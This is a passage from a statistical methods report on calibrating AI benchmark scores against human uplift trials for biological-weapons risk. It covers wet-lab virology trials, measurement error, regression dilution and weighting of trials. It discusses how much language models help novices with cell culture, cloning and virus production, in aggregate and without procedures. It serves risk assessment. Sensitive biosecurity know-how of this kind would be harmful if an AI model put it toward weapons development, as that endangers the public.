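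A difference in the AI models is not a good explanation either. Participants in both studies could use o3, Claude Opus 4 and models from the Gemini 2.5 family. On a calibration plot, the two studies would sit at nearly the same benchmark score, though their exact positions are uncertain because participants could choose among the models. They would be about 1.5 apart vertically, in log risk ratios, which is as much as 50 benchmark points would produce in the running example.

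Much of the gap probably comes from what the participants had to do. A novice can copy a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, but has to carry out its advice about cells by hand. The uplift also varies widely within the computer study. On the Virology Capabilities Test, average scores were 0.277 with language models and 0.051 without, a ratio of 5.4. On a long virology design task, people with language models scored slightly lower than those without, at 0.534 against 0.582. The researchers had given everyone the scientific paper that contained the method. They suspect that participants therefore had to read rather than search for information, which left the AI with little to add.

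For a developer concerned about real weapons, the wet-lab trial is the more relevant anchor because its participants had to produce something that worked. The computer study more precisely measures an earlier part of the process. Neither can replace the other, and a line fitted to a mix of both types would mostly reflect which AI models happened to be tested in which type of study.

### Smaller trials and graded plans

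Most other trials are much smaller. Hong and colleagues cite earlier hands-on laboratory studies with ten participants or fewer. Suppose such a study has five people in each group, and four succeed with AI and two without it. The risk ratio is 2 and the standard error is 0.59, so the interval runs from 0.6 to 6.4. This range includes both no uplift and uplift above the threshold of 4.5.

Developers' own trials have often been small too. Zhang and colleagues say earlier uplift studies had 8 to 10 participants, and mention Anthropic's trials with Claude 3.7 and Claude 4, in which novices planned how to acquire biological weapons. The uplift in these trials contributed to Anthropic's decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4.

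Anthropic has since run trials that scored the work of PhD-level biologists instead of marking it pass or fail. Participants with Claude Opus 4.5 scored 1.97 times as high on a virology task as those with only the internet. Participants with Claude Mythos Preview averaged 0.64 and those without it averaged 0.37, a ratio of 1.73.

Graded scores make small trials more precise because everyone contributes information, not only those who succeed. If individual scores had an SD of 0.2 and each group had 16 people, the standard error of the log of the 1.73 ratio would be about 0.16, a quarter of the standard error for the core sequence in the wet lab. But a ratio of scores isn't a ratio of success rates. Anthropic's graders found none of the plans in the Mythos Preview trial fully viable. If only viable plans count as successes, the success rate was zero in both groups and the risk ratio is undefined.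 An analyst who plotted the 1.73 on the same axis as a risk ratio from a trial that counted successes would be assuming that a plan with a 73 percent higher score is 73 percent more likely to work.

### Errors outside the confidence interval

A standard error calculated from counts covers only chance variation in who was assigned to each group and who succeeded. Several other errors can affect an uplift result, and some would not shrink even in a trial with thousands of participants.

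*Drop-out.* In the wet-lab trial, 25 of the 153 participants left early or missed too many sessions. Hong and colleagues counted them as not having completed the trial but kept them in the main analysis. Leaving them out changed the estimate little, because 13 came from the AI group and 12 from the other. The risk ratio for cell culture rose only from 1.25 to 1.28, but the p-value fell from 0.059 to 0.025, so a reader who looks only for statistical significance would draw different conclusions from nearly identical estimates. Drop-out distorts the estimate more when one group loses many more people than the other.

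*AI use in the control group.* Four of the 76 people in the internet group said they had occasionally used AI tools, in at most a quarter of sessions. Leaving them out did not change any conclusions. Even if these four had benefited as much as the AI group, a true success ratio of 4.5 would have been observed as 3.8, a modest error of −0.17 on the log scale. In the computer study, Zhang and colleagues could not rule out that some people used AI outside the study's platform. They consider it unlikely because most of those answering the written questions were staff on an hourly wage, with no bonus for good answers. The lack of a bonus may also have made people without AI quicker to give up on hard questions, which would have increased the measured uplift.

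In the computer study, ten people answered questions from a pool of 206. Each person worked under both conditions, so differences in general ability largely cancel out, but differences in how much each person gains from AI do not. If this gain varied between people with an SD of 0.5 on the log scale, the average over ten people would have a standard error of 0.5/√10 = 0.16 from this variation alone, no matter how many questions they answered. An analysis that treats the answers as independent misses this part of the error.

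*Changes to the tasks and rules.* After the trial ended, the wet-lab researchers lowered the standard for successful virus production to a fifth of its original level, because the small amounts of material they had supplied made the original level too hard to reach. They did this before they knew who had been in which group, so they could not have chosen the standard to favor either one. The choice of standard still affects the number of successes, and therefore the risk ratio and its standard error. Participants also had to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production, so the ratio of 1.54 for virus production includes any help the models gave with growing the cells.

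Laboratory instruments determined most outcomes in the wet-lab trial, and the staff who assessed the samples did not know which group they came from. Written plans need human graders, who can disagree, as Anthropic's chemists did about Mythos 5.1. If one expert grades all the plans, the effect of that expert's strictness partly cancels out in the ratio, but a preference for the long, orderly text that language models write would favor the AI group every time. The computer study found that answers written with AI were on average 38 words longer and more often contained step-by-step lists, so even graders who are not told which group wrote an answer might guess.

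### Why the wet-lab result was low

A low uplift result can mean that hands-on skill is the obstacle, or that the AI gave bad advice. Better models would fix only the bad advice. Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) tried to separate these two explanations for the cloning task in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a reanalysis by SecureBio and the research institute RAND.

For this task, participants had to pick the right pieces of DNA from a list before assembling them. Of the 60 people in the AI group who requested materials, the original trial recorded only four as choosing the wrong ones. Twelve of the 56 who had apparently chosen correctly went on to produce the correct DNA. The success rate for the laboratory work was therefore 21 percent, and manual skill looked like the main obstacle.

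Rodriguez and colleagues found that many people had requested several pieces, only some of which were right. They checked the laboratory notebooks for what each person had used in their last attempt. In that attempt, 27 people had used the wrong pieces and another four had used the wrong assembly method. Only 29 had a plan that could have worked, and 12 of them (41 percent) succeeded.

With 29 people, that percentage has a standard error of about 9 points. It may also be too high for the whole group, since people who recognised the right DNA were probably more careful or better informed. The reanalysis doesn't change the trial's risk ratio for cloning, because the number of final successes is the same. To tell how much the bad advice reduced uplift, an analyst would also need to know how often the internet group had a workable plan.

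The finding weakens the case for applying this result to newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. They expect that a new trial could find more uplift. On a calibration plot, the trial is still a valid but noisy data point for mid-2025 models. A developer would need other evidence to argue that the need for manual skill will keep uplift low regardless of benchmark scores.

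### Expert estimates instead of trials

For many kinds of harm, nobody can run a realistic trial. An analyst can instead ask experts how much a model with a given benchmark score would help an attacker. SaferAI, a non-profit, used this approach to translate scores on Cybench and BountyBench into estimates of the risk from cyberattacks.

Expert estimates look precise because averaging reduces the visible error, which is the disagreement between experts. If ten experts give log risk ratios with an SD of 0.5, the standard error of their average is 0.16, far smaller than the 0.65 of the wet-lab trial. But experts who read the same papers and rely on the same analogies may all be wrong in the same direction, and this shared error can't be measured from the spread of their answers. Suppose it has an SD of 0.4. The total error is then √(0.16² + 0.4²) = 0.43, and asking a hundred experts instead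 of ten would only reduce it to about 0.40.

The wet-lab trial offers a rare chance to compare such estimates with an outcome. In a companion study, subject-matter experts and people with strong forecasting records predicted that 27 percent of participants with language models and 12 percent of those without would complete the core sequence. The actual figures were 5.2 and 6.6 percent. At the predicted rate, about 21 people in the AI group would have succeeded. Only four did, and the difference is much too large to be chance.

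The forecasters' two percentages imply a risk ratio of 2.25, which is inside the trial's interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The trial shows that they overestimated how easy the tasks were, but it is too noisy to show that they overestimated the effect of AI. Hong and colleagues note that forecasters tend to overestimate treatment effects in social science.

If experts overestimate uplift by the same amount for every AI model, the calibration line moves up and the cut-off score becomes too strict. A shared underestimate would be more dangerous, because it would let models with real uplift pass. If experts see the benchmark scores, their beliefs about how strongly scores and harm are related also influence their estimates. The line then partly reflects those beliefs and cannot serve as independent evidence for them.

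### Anchor reliability

The reliability ratio can also describe uplift results, with true uplift and anchor error in place of true score and benchmark error:

anchor reliability = variance of y / (variance of y + variance of v)

In the running example, true uplift varies for two reasons. The true scores have an SD of 10 points, and each point adds 0.03, which gives a variance of (0.03 × 10)² = 0.09. The scatter about the line adds 0.15² = 0.0225. The total is 0.1125, an SD of about 0.34. The anchor error has a variance of 0.4² = 0.16, so

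anchor reliability = 0.1125 / (0.1125 + 0.16) = 0.41

Almost 60 percent of the variation in observed uplift is noise, compared with 20 percent of the variation in benchmark scores. If researchers repeated the trials independently on the same AI models, the two sets of results would have a correlation of only about 0.41.

The standard errors from the wet-lab trial show how much this figure depends on the number of successes. The values below have the same true variance as the running example and differ only in the error.

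| Precision of the trials | SD of the anchor error | Anchor reliability |
|---|---|---|
| Core sequence, as observed | 0.65 | 0.21 |
| Running example | 0.40 | 0.41 |
| Core sequence, at the success rates the researchers had planned for | 0.28 | 0.59 |
| Cell culture | 0.13 | 0.87 |

The last row is too optimistic because it assumes that AI models differ as much in their effect on cell culture as in their effect on the whole process. The risk ratio for cell culture cannot exceed 1.8, which keeps the differences there small. If the SD of true uplift on cell culture were a third as large, at 0.11, the reliability would be about 0.43. The easier endpoint would then be hardly better than the running example at telling AI models apart, and it would still measure less of the harm.

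For real anchor studies, an analyst can estimate the error variance from the counts, but estimating the variance of true uplift requires comparable trials of several AI models. The wet-lab trial and the computer study don't meet this requirement because they tested similar models on different tasks. Errors that the counts miss, such as AI use in the control group or a biased grader, make the true reliability lower than the calculated one if they vary from trial to trial. Trials with very few successes have biased log risk ratios, and they deserve less weight than precise trials when an analyst fits the line.

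## Why benchmark noise flattens the calibration line

An AI model with a very high benchmark score is probably capable, but it probably also had some luck. In the running example, where the average true score is 50, an observed score of 65 could come from a model with a true score of 60 and 5 points of good luck, or from one with a true score of 70 and 5 points of bad luck. Models with a true score of 60 are more common because 60 is closer to the mean. Among the models that score 65, lucky ones therefore outnumber unlucky ones. If the true scores and the errors both follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the average true score of these models is

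50 + 0.80 × (65 − 50) = 62

where 0.80 is the reliability ratio.

Uplift depends on the true score. A model with a true score of 65 has an average uplift of 0.8 + 15 × 0.03 = 1.25, but models with an observed score of 65 average only 1.16 because their true scores average 62. Models with low observed scores are more likely to have had bad luck than good, so those with an observed score of 35 have an average true score of 38 and an average uplift of 0.44 instead of 0.35.

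A line from 0.44 at a score of 35 to 1.16 at a score of 65 rises by 0.72 over 30 points, or 0.024 per point, compared with a true slope of 0.03. This flattening is called regression dilution, or attenuation.

### The slope formula

Ordinary least squares picks the line with the smallest total of squared vertical distances to the points. With one predictor, the slope of that line is

naive slope = covariance of X and Y / variance of X

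The covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. With the measurement model from the first section, it becomes

covariance of (x + u) and (a + bx + e + v) = b × variance of x

The constant a drops out because it does not vary. The terms with u, v and e drop out because, under the model, these errors are unrelated to x and to one another. In the running example, the covariance is 0.03 × 100 = 3, the same as it would be without measurement error.

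The variance of X does change, because the variance of the error adds to the variance of the true scores. It is 100 + 25 = 125. With exact scores the slope would be 3/100 = 0.03, but with noisy ones it is 3/125 = 0.024. In general, as the number of anchor studies grows, the naive slope tends to

b × variance of x / (variance of x + variance of u) = b × reliability ratio

*Random measurement error and regression dilution bias* (Hutcheon, Chiolero and Hanley, 2010) shows the effect with four imaginary patients whose blood pressure and heart size measurements lie exactly on a line with a slope of 1. Errors of 10 units up or down in the blood pressure readings reduce the slope to 0.71, and errors of 20 units reduce it to 0.38. The larger errors widen the range of the readings from 120–160 to 100–170, but the heart size values stay the same, so the best-fitting line is flatter. The formula gives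 the same slopes for a true variance of 250 and error variances of 100 and 400, since 250/(250 + 100) = 0.71 and 250/(250 + 400) = 0.38.

The derivation requires only that the error be uncorrelated with the true score x, not independent of it. Errors near the top of a benchmark's scale are smaller and lopsided, but they still average zero for every model, so they meet this requirement. The formula then holds with the average error variance. However, because the errors vary in size and shape along the scale, a straight line may fit the observed scores less well.

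If a benchmark is unrelated to harm, so that b is zero, noise in its scores leaves the naive slope at zero on average. *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error* notes that with a single noisy predictor, a significance test for the slope remains valid but has less power to detect a real relation.

The naive line also has a different intercept. Both lines pass through the mean, where the score is 50 and the uplift is 0.8, so the flatter naive line is too high at scores below 50 and too low above that. At a true score of 70, the true line gives an uplift of 1.40 and the naive line gives 1.28. The error grows with distance from the mean, and a cut-off score for severe harm is likely to be far from the mean.

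If a new model comes from the same population and takes an equally noisy test, the naive line correctly gives the average uplift of models with that observed score. But it does not correctly describe how uplift rises with capability. It also gives wrong predictions if the new test is less noisy than the old ones, for example because the developer averages ten runs for the new model but ran each model on the plot only once.

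### More trials or better scores

Adding anchor studies does not remove the bias, because each additional model has its own benchmark error and the variance of X stays at 125. More studies make the biased slope more precise, and Hutcheon and colleagues describe such estimates as "more precisely wrong". In the running example, the naive slope has a standard error of about 0.015 with 10 anchor studies, 0.004 with 100 and 0.0013 with 1,000. With 1,000 studies, the 95 percent interval would run from about 0.021 to 0.027 and exclude the true slope of 0.03.

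Nobody has 1,000 uplift trials to calibrate against. With ten trials, the bias of 0.006 is less than half the standard error, and it doesn't equal the standard error until there are nearly 50. Regression dilution is therefore likely to be a smaller problem for a real calibration line than the shortage of trials.

More items and runs reduce the bias because they shrink the benchmark error. The table uses the earlier split of the error variance, with 15 units from the interaction between models and items and 10 from differences between runs.

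| Benchmark | Error variance | Reliability ratio | Naive slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 items, one run | 50 | 0.67 | 0.020 |
| 50 items, one run (running example) | 25 | 0.80 | 0.024 |
| 50 items, five runs | 17 | 0.85 | 0.026 |
| 50 items, unlimited runs | 15 | 0.87 | 0.026 |
| 200 items, one run | 6.25 | 0.94 | 0.028 |
| 200 items, five runs | 4.25 | 0.96 | 0.029 |

The improvement has to apply to the models that already have anchor studies, because their scores determine the slope. Retesting them costs much less than a new trial, if the developer can still run the same versions.

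Hutcheon and colleagues cite a study of home blood pressure readings that shows how averaging repeated measurements can change an estimate. The estimated rate of cardiovascular disease rose by 2.0 percent for each additional unit of pressure when each person had one reading, and by 3.5 percent when eight readings were averaged.

Studying a wider range of models also raises the reliability ratio. For models close in ability, the earlier ratio of 0.39 would give a naive slope of 0.012. Adding much weaker, older models would make the slope steeper and closer to its true value, as long as the relation is a straight line.

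Picking the models with the most extreme benchmark scores does not reduce the flattening. The statistician Joseph Berkson pointed out in 1950 that error in the predictor, here the benchmark score, biases the fitted line whether the sample is random or taken at selected values of the predictor. Models with extreme observed scores also tend to have had unusually good or bad luck, so choosing them increases the spread of the errors along with the spread of true ability. The developer should choose models by something unrelated to luck on the test, such as their generation or the amount of computing power used to train them.

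### Spearman's formula for correlations

Analysts often report how closely a benchmark tracks harm as a correlation instead of a slope. The psychologist Charles Spearman worked out the effect of noise on correlations in 1904, and according to *Inflation in epidemiology* he discussed it as "attenuation by errors". His result is

observed correlation = true correlation × √(benchmark reliability × anchor reliability)

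A correlation is the covariance divided by the standard deviations of both variables. Independent errors in either variable increase its standard deviation without changing the covariance, so they lower the correlation. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the theory of statistics* gives a short proof along these lines, and adds that more observations can't reduce the difference between the observed and true correlations.

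In the running example, the true correlation is 3/(10 × 0.335) = 0.89. The benchmark reliability is 0.80 and the anchor reliability is 0.41, so the observed correlation is

0.89 × √(0.80 × 0.41) = 0.51

R-squared is the square of the correlation, and gives the share of the variation in uplift that the line accounts for.

| Errors present | Correlation | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.89 | 0.80 |
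| Benchmark error only | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Anchor error only | 0.57 | 0.33 |
| Both | 0.51 | 0.26 |

Most of the fall in R-squared comes from measurement error in the anchor trials. An error-free benchmark would raise the observed R-squared only from 0.26 to 0.33, but error-free trials would raise it to 0.64.

In this example, true scores account for 80 percent of the differences in true uplift, but a reader who saw only the R-squared of 0.26 might conclude that the benchmark is weakly related to harm. Exact measurements could also produce an R-squared of 0.26 if the benchmark really were a poor predictor of harm. Telling the two cases apart requires knowing the reliabilities. With few trials, the correlation is also very uncertain. For ten anchor studies and an observed correlation of 0.51, the 95 percent interval runs from about −0.17 to 0.86.

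Spearman (1910) reports that early critics questioned whether the formula suited psychology, because a person's second result may differ from the first through practice or fatigue. The two tests then measure somewhat different things, and the difference between their results is not random error. This objection is weaker for a language model, which does not tire or learn between separate runs unless the software around it stores what happened. It would apply if the developer updated the model between the tests.

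### Two noisy benchmarks

Noise does not always flatten a slope when an analyst predicts uplift from two benchmarks at once, for instance to check whether a virology test adds anything to a test of general reasoning.

Suppose true scores on the virology and reasoning tests each have an SD of 10 points, their correlation is 0.6, and each additional point on either test adds 0.015 to uplift. The virology test has the usual error SD of 5 points. The fitted coefficients then also depend on the noise in the reasoning test.

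| | Virology coefficient | Reasoning coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| True values | 0.015 | 0.015 |
| Reasoning test exact | 0.011 | 0.018 |
| Reasoning test with an error SD of 10 | 0.016 | 0.007 |

Because the two abilities are related, each score carries some information about the other ability, and the regression attributes part of the noisier test's effect to the more exact one. In the last row, the virology coefficient is slightly too high even though the virology scores contain error. For the same reason, a benchmark with no effect of its own can get a positive coefficient if it correlates with a noisy benchmark that does have an effect.

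Brakenhoff, van Smeden and colleagues (2018), in *Random measurement error*, showed this with data from 7,395 patients with vascular disease. They treated the recorded values as exact, added random errors, and re-estimated how strongly systolic blood pressure (the higher of the two numbers in a reading) predicted heart attacks, strokes and cardiovascular deaths. Noise in systolic pressure alone weakened the estimated relation. Noise in a second predictor weakened it further when that predictor was diastolic pressure (the lower number), but strengthened it when the predictor was the ankle-brachial index, which compares blood pressure in the ankle and the arm. When both systolic pressure and the index had noise, the estimates ranged from far too low to far too high.

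The direction of the bias depended on how the predictors were related to each other and to the outcome. When an analyst uses several benchmarks, noise therefore may not shrink every coefficient toward zero.

### Curved relations

Uplift may not rise in a straight line. A novice who needs help with every step of a long process might gain almost nothing until a model is reliable at all of them, and then gain a great deal.

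Suppose true uplift is zero up to a true score of 60 and then rises by 0.06 per point. With the benchmark noise of the running example, some models with an observed score of 60 have true scores above 60, so the average uplift at that observed score is about 0.06 instead of zero. Among models with an observed score of 70, the average uplift is about 0.37 instead of 0.60, because noise raised many of their observed scores above their true scores. The sharp corner at 60 therefore becomes a gradual bend, with the observed curve steeper than the true one just below 60, where the true curve is flat, and less steep above 60.

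If the relationship between score and uplift is a smooth curve, noise reduces its bend more than its overall slope. When uplift depends partly on the square of the true score's distance from the mean, and the scores and errors are normally distributed, the coefficient on that squared term is multiplied by the square of the reliability ratio. With a ratio of 0.80, the slope at the mean keeps 80 percent of its size, while the curvature keeps only 64 percent.

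Toxicologists face the same difficulty when they ask whether a chemical has a safe dose. In some cases, studies of human populations appear to show harm rising steadily from the lowest doses, while animal studies suggest a threshold. *Linear low-dose extrapolation for noncancer health effects is the exception* notes that errors in people's recorded exposure spread the data along the exposure axis and generally make a trend look flatter than it is. Noise in benchmark scores can have the same effect, so a straight-looking calibration plot is weak evidence that uplift has no sudden rise.

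### When participants choose the model

In the cases so far, the observed score varies around the true one, whereas with Berkson error the true value varies around an assigned one. The course notes *Highlights / Key Concepts in NKNW4 Chapter 4* (1999) give the example of a thermostat. An experimenter sets it to 22 degrees and records 22, but the actual temperature varies slightly around that.

If W is the assigned score and d is the departure of the true score from it, then

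x = W + d

y = a + bW + (bd + e)

When d averages zero and is unrelated to W, the slope of uplift on W is still b, and the term bd only adds scatter. The assigned values vary less than the true ones, whereas classical error makes the observed values vary more.

Berkson error often arises when researchers give everyone in a group the group's average. *Measurement error in time-series analysis* describes a radon study that used an area average for people without a measurement of their own. This does not bias a simple regression slope if the averages are exact and exposure varies equally within each area. Using predicted values can also leave the slope unbiased. In *Berkson Error*, Arslan (2026) had expected to need a correction when he used predictions from one regression as predictors in another, but his simulations showed no bias because the first regression had already pulled the estimates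 towards the mean. Some methods of correcting a calibration line rely on this.

Uplift trials can create Berkson error when participants choose freely among several AI models, as they could in both the wet-lab trial and the computer study. The calibration plot needs one score for the whole trial. Suppose the three available models have true scores of 40, 50 and 60, and the analyst assigns the trial their average, 50. If half the participants use the best model, 30 percent the middle one and 20 percent the weakest, the average true score in use is 53. The trial's uplift is then 0.09 higher than expected for a score of 50. In another trial, participants might favor the weaker models, and the uplift would be lower than expected.

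If these departures have an SD of 3 points across trials and are unrelated to the assigned score, the slope stays at 0.03. The SD of the scatter rises from 0.15 to about 0.17, a small increase compared with an anchor error of 0.4. The log risk ratio also shifts up slightly because a trial compares average success rates rather than average logs. With equal use of the three models, it would be 0.83 instead of 0.80.

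The assigned average still contains ordinary benchmark error if it comes from observed scores. Averaging three models reduces the error variance from 25 to about 8, but the averages may also vary less between trials than single-model scores. If each trial used three unrelated models from the population, the error variance and the variance of the scores would both fall by two-thirds, and the reliability ratio would remain 0.80. If each trial used three models of similar ability, the ratio would be closer to 0.92.

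Assigning the best model's score means the departures no longer average zero, because most participants will have used a weaker model at least some of the time. If the average score in use is always 5 points below the best, the slope is still correct, but the line is too low by 5 × 0.03 = 0.15 and would understate the uplift from a new model that people used on its own.

The gap may also change as models improve. If it grows by 1 point for every 10-point rise in the best score, the slope falls from 0.03 to 0.027. If it shrinks at that rate, perhaps because participants get better at finding the strongest model, the slope rises to 0.033.

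The best score is an even worse choice because luck tends to inflate it. When three equally capable models take a test with an error SD of 5 points, the highest observed score is on average about 4 points above their shared true score. Using that score would lower the line by roughly another 0.13.

If researchers recorded which models participants used, they could weight the scores by use. This would be better than guessing the weights, although participants may consult one model many times and then follow the advice of another. Researchers could instead randomly assign each participant to one model. Each model would then have its own point on the plot, but each point would be based on fewer participants.

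## What trial noise does to the calibration line

Noise in the uplift trials makes the slope of the calibration line much less certain. Unlike noise in the benchmark, it does not flatten the line on average.

Putting the anchor error into the equation for the line shows why:

Y = a + bx + (e + v)

The anchor error v is added to the scatter e. If v averages zero and is unrelated to the benchmark score, the two behave like a single, larger scatter. The anchor error then changes neither the covariance of X and Y nor the variance of X, so in the running example the naive slope averages 0.024 whether the trials are exact or noisy.

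In the blog post *simulation to understand measurement error in regression* (2024), the statistician Andrew Gelman describes using simulated data to show a class how noise in x affects a regression line differently from noise in y. He generated 1,000 points with x spread evenly between 0 and 10 and a slope of 0.3. Noise in y moves the points up and down around the same line. Gelman also added noise with an SD of 4 to x, which should cut the slope to about 0.10 according to the reliability formula.

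Hutcheon and colleagues also added errors to the heart sizes of their four imaginary patients. The slope stayed at 1.00, but its standard error rose from 0 to 0.45 with errors of 10 units and to 0.89 with errors of 20.

### Five anchor studies

Suppose a developer has five AI models with both a benchmark score and an uplift trial, which would be a lot by current standards. The standard error of the slope is

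SE = √(residual variance / ((n − 1) × variance of X))

where n is the number of models and the residual variance measures how far the points lie above or below the fitted line. In the running example, it has three parts. The anchor error contributes 0.16 and the scatter contributes 0.0225. Benchmark error contributes another 0.018, because models with the same observed score differ in true score and therefore in uplift. The total is 0.2005, and 80 percent of it comes from the trials.

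If the variances in the sample equal their expected values, the result is

SE = √(0.2005 / (4 × 125)) = 0.020

With exact trials, the residual variance would be 0.0405 and the standard error 0.009. The table compares the four possible cases.

| Errors present | Average slope | Standard error with five anchors | Slope divided by standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.030 | 0.0075 | 4.0 |
| Benchmark error only | 0.024 | 0.009 | 2.7 |
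| Anchor error only | 0.030 | 0.021 | 1.4 |
| Both | 0.024 | 0.020 | 1.2 |

Removing all error from the benchmark would raise the last figure only from 1.2 to 1.4, while removing all error from the trials would raise it to 2.7. With both errors present, about 12 percent of such five-model samples would produce a line that slopes downwards, as if more capable models gave less help, compared with fewer than 1 percent if the trials had no error.

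Five points leave only three degrees of freedom for estimating the residual variance, so a 95 percent interval extends 3.18 standard errors in each direction instead of the usual 1.96. For an estimated slope of 0.024, the interval runs from −0.040 to 0.088, which includes both no relation and one almost three times as steep as the true relation.

Even this is somewhat optimistic, because in some samples of five models the benchmark scores will lie close together, which makes the slope harder to estimate. Across many samples, the slopes would have an SD of about 0.028. The earlier figure of 0.015 for ten anchor studies already includes this effect, and would be 0.013 if the spread of scores were held at its expected value.

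With five anchors, the dilution bias of 0.006 is less than a third of the standard error. The expected squared error of the slope is the squared bias plus the squared standard error, and the squared bias makes up only 8 percent of the total. A developer who corrects for dilution but ignores the uncertainty in the slope is therefore ignoring the larger source of error.

### More trials or larger ones

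Unlike dilution, the imprecision shrinks as the developer adds anchor studies. Hutcheon and colleagues calculate how many observations a noisy outcome requires by dividing the number needed with exact measurements by the outcome's reliability. A study that needs 100 patients with exact measurements needs 167 if the reliability is 0.6.

In the running example, matching the precision of five exact trials would take about 21 trials with the anchor reliability of 0.41, rather than the 12 this rule gives. The rule works well when the predictor explains little of the outcome, but here true scores explain most of the differences in true uplift. Exact trials would therefore lie fairly close to the line, and noise makes the residual variance five times as large.

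A developer who can afford twice as many participants could double the size of each of the five trials or run ten trials of the original size. Doubling the size halves the variance of the anchor error and lowers the standard error of the slope from 0.020 to 0.016. Running ten trials lowers it to 0.013, because the extra AI models also average out the scatter and the benchmark error, which larger trials don't reduce. Ten trials also leave eight degrees of freedom instead of three, which narrows the interval further. This comparison ignores the fixed costs of setting up a trial, which may be large for wet-lab work, and very small trials have their own problems when few people succeed.

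### Weighting the trials

Real trials differ in precision, and a line fitted by ordinary least squares treats them all alike. Political scientists often face this problem when they compare countries using survey results. Lewis and Linzer (2005), in *Estimating Regression Models in Which the Dependent Variable Is Based on Estimates*, show that the best weight for each observation is

weight = 1 / (trial variance + scatter variance)

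where the trial variance is the square of the trial's standard error. Researchers who relate the results of several studies to a feature of the studies use the same weights, as *Extending the coefficient of variation for measuring heterogeneity following a meta-regression* (2021) sets out.

The wet-lab trial had standard errors of 0.13 for cell culture and 0.65 for the core sequence. Two trials with those standard errors, on the same endpoint, would have weights of

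1 / (0.13² + 0.15²) = 25.4

1 / (0.65² + 0.15²) = 2.2

The precise trial therefore gets about eleven times as much weight as the imprecise one. In a fit to observed benchmark scores, the denominator should also include the 0.018 from benchmark error, which lowers the ratio to about eight.

Weighting by the trial variance alone is a common mistake, and it makes the ratio of the weights 25 to one. These weights would be right only if every AI model would lie exactly on the line when measured without trial error, but even a huge trial doesn't reduce the scatter around the line. With a scatter SD of 0.15, no trial's weight can exceed 1/0.0225 = 44, about eight times the weight of a trial with a standard error of 0.4. Without the scatter term, the weight has no limit, and one large trial could determine the height of the line almost by itself.

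Lewis and Linzer used simulations with 30 observations to measure how much sampling error degrades a regression. In one simulation, sampling error made up 70 percent of the residual variance, and the largest sampling variance was on average about 200 times the smallest.

| Method | Actual SD of the slope | Average reported standard error |
|---|---|---|
| No weights | 0.211 | 0.188 |
| Weights from sampling variance alone | 0.228 | 0.158 |
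| Weights from sampling variance plus scatter | 0.189 | 0.174 |

Weighting by sampling variance alone gave a less precise slope than not weighting, but made the slope look the most precise. The actual spread of the slope estimates was 44 percent larger than the reported standard error. In simulations with 30 observations, this weighting did better than no weighting only when sampling error made up about 80 percent or more of the residual variance.

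The running example is at that boundary, which is unusual in political science. The variance of its anchor error is 1.4 times the variance of true uplift, whereas the sampling variance in the survey data that Lewis and Linzer reanalysed was about half a percent of all other variance in the outcome.

Calculating the correct weights requires a value for the scatter. When all trials are equally precise, the method Lewis and Linzer recommend amounts to subtracting the trial variance from the residual variance. At the expected values, this gives 0.2005 − 0.16 = 0.0405, which is the scatter plus the contribution of benchmark error. But five anchors give such a rough estimate of the residual variance that it will fall below 0.16 about half the time if the errors are normally distributed, making the estimated scatter negative. Lewis and Linzer suggest replacing a negative estimate with zero, which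 brings back the weights they warn against.

According to *Fixed-effects model* (2020), it is hard to estimate the variance between studies reliably with most existing methods when there are only a few studies. With five anchors, an analyst would do better to fit the line several times, assuming a different plausible SD for the scatter each time (such as 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4), and report how much the slope changes.

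Robust standard errors, which allow for unequal precision without modelling it, are also doubtful here. A conservative version worked well in the simulations with 30 observations. But according to the guide to the software package *robumeta* (2015), p-values from the package's own robust method are unreliable below four degrees of freedom, and five anchors leave at most three.

Weights can also introduce bias, because the analyst calculates a trial's standard error from the same success counts as its uplift. Suppose that 6 of 20 people succeed with AI, and that the true success rate without it is 10 percent. A control group of 20 would have two successes on average but might easily have one or three. With one success, the log risk ratio is 1.79 and its variance is 1.07. With three, they are 0.69 and 0.40. The trial that shows less uplift therefore gets more than two and a half times the weight.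 This bias is stronger where AI helps more, so it tends to lower the upper end of the line.

Kulinskaya and Hoaglin (2022), in *Simulations for the Q statistic with constant and inverse variance weights*, avoid this by using the weight n₁n₀/(n₁ + n₀), where n₁ and n₀ are the sizes of the two groups. This weight does not depend on who succeeded. They report that such weights performed well in their earlier work on averaging effects across studies. But these weights also don't account for the scatter, so they can give a very large trial too much influence.

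### Rare successes

Anchor error leaves the slope unbiased only if the error averages zero at every level of true uplift. Trials with few successes break this condition. If nobody in a group succeeds, the logarithm of the success rate is undefined, so analysts usually add 0.5 to the counts.

Consider trials with 20 people in each group, in which 3 percent succeed without AI and 9 percent with it. The true log risk ratio is the logarithm of 3, or 1.10. To find the average result, an analyst can list every possible pair of counts, calculate

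log((successes with AI + ½) / (successes without AI + ½))

for each pair, and weight the results by how often the pair occurs. The average is 0.76, a ratio of about 2.1 instead of 3.

Most of the shortfall comes from the control group. In 54 percent of trials, none of its 20 members succeeds, and the added half makes the estimated rate 0.5/20.5 = 2.4 percent. A single success makes it 7.3 percent. Averaged on the log scale, the control group's estimates give a rate of about 4.3 percent instead of the correct 3 percent. The estimates for the group with AI average 9.3 percent, close to the correct 9 percent.

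| True risk ratio | True log risk ratio | Average measured log risk ratio |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.10 | 0.76 |
| 4.5 | 1.50 | 1.14 |

The error is zero for an AI model that gives no help and grows with uplift, so it flattens the calibration line. The measured rise from no uplift to the harm threshold is 1.14 instead of 1.50, about a quarter too small, before benchmark noise has any effect.

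Adding a half works reasonably well in larger trials. Kulinskaya and Hoaglin cite earlier work showing that, if the analyst also adds a half to the group size, the bias in the log of a success rate becomes very small as the groups grow. With 200 people per group and the same success rates of 3 and 9 percent, the average result would be within 0.01 of the correct 1.10. The bias depends on the expected number of successes, which rises from 0.6 to 6 in the control group.

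Adding more small trials does not solve the problem. Hanada and Sugimoto (2025) prove this in *Random-effects meta-analysis via generalized linear mixed models* for averages of biased estimates, using the log odds ratio as their main example. The bias depends on the size of each trial and does not shrink as trials are added, but the interval around the average does, so with enough trials a significance test is certain to reject the true value.

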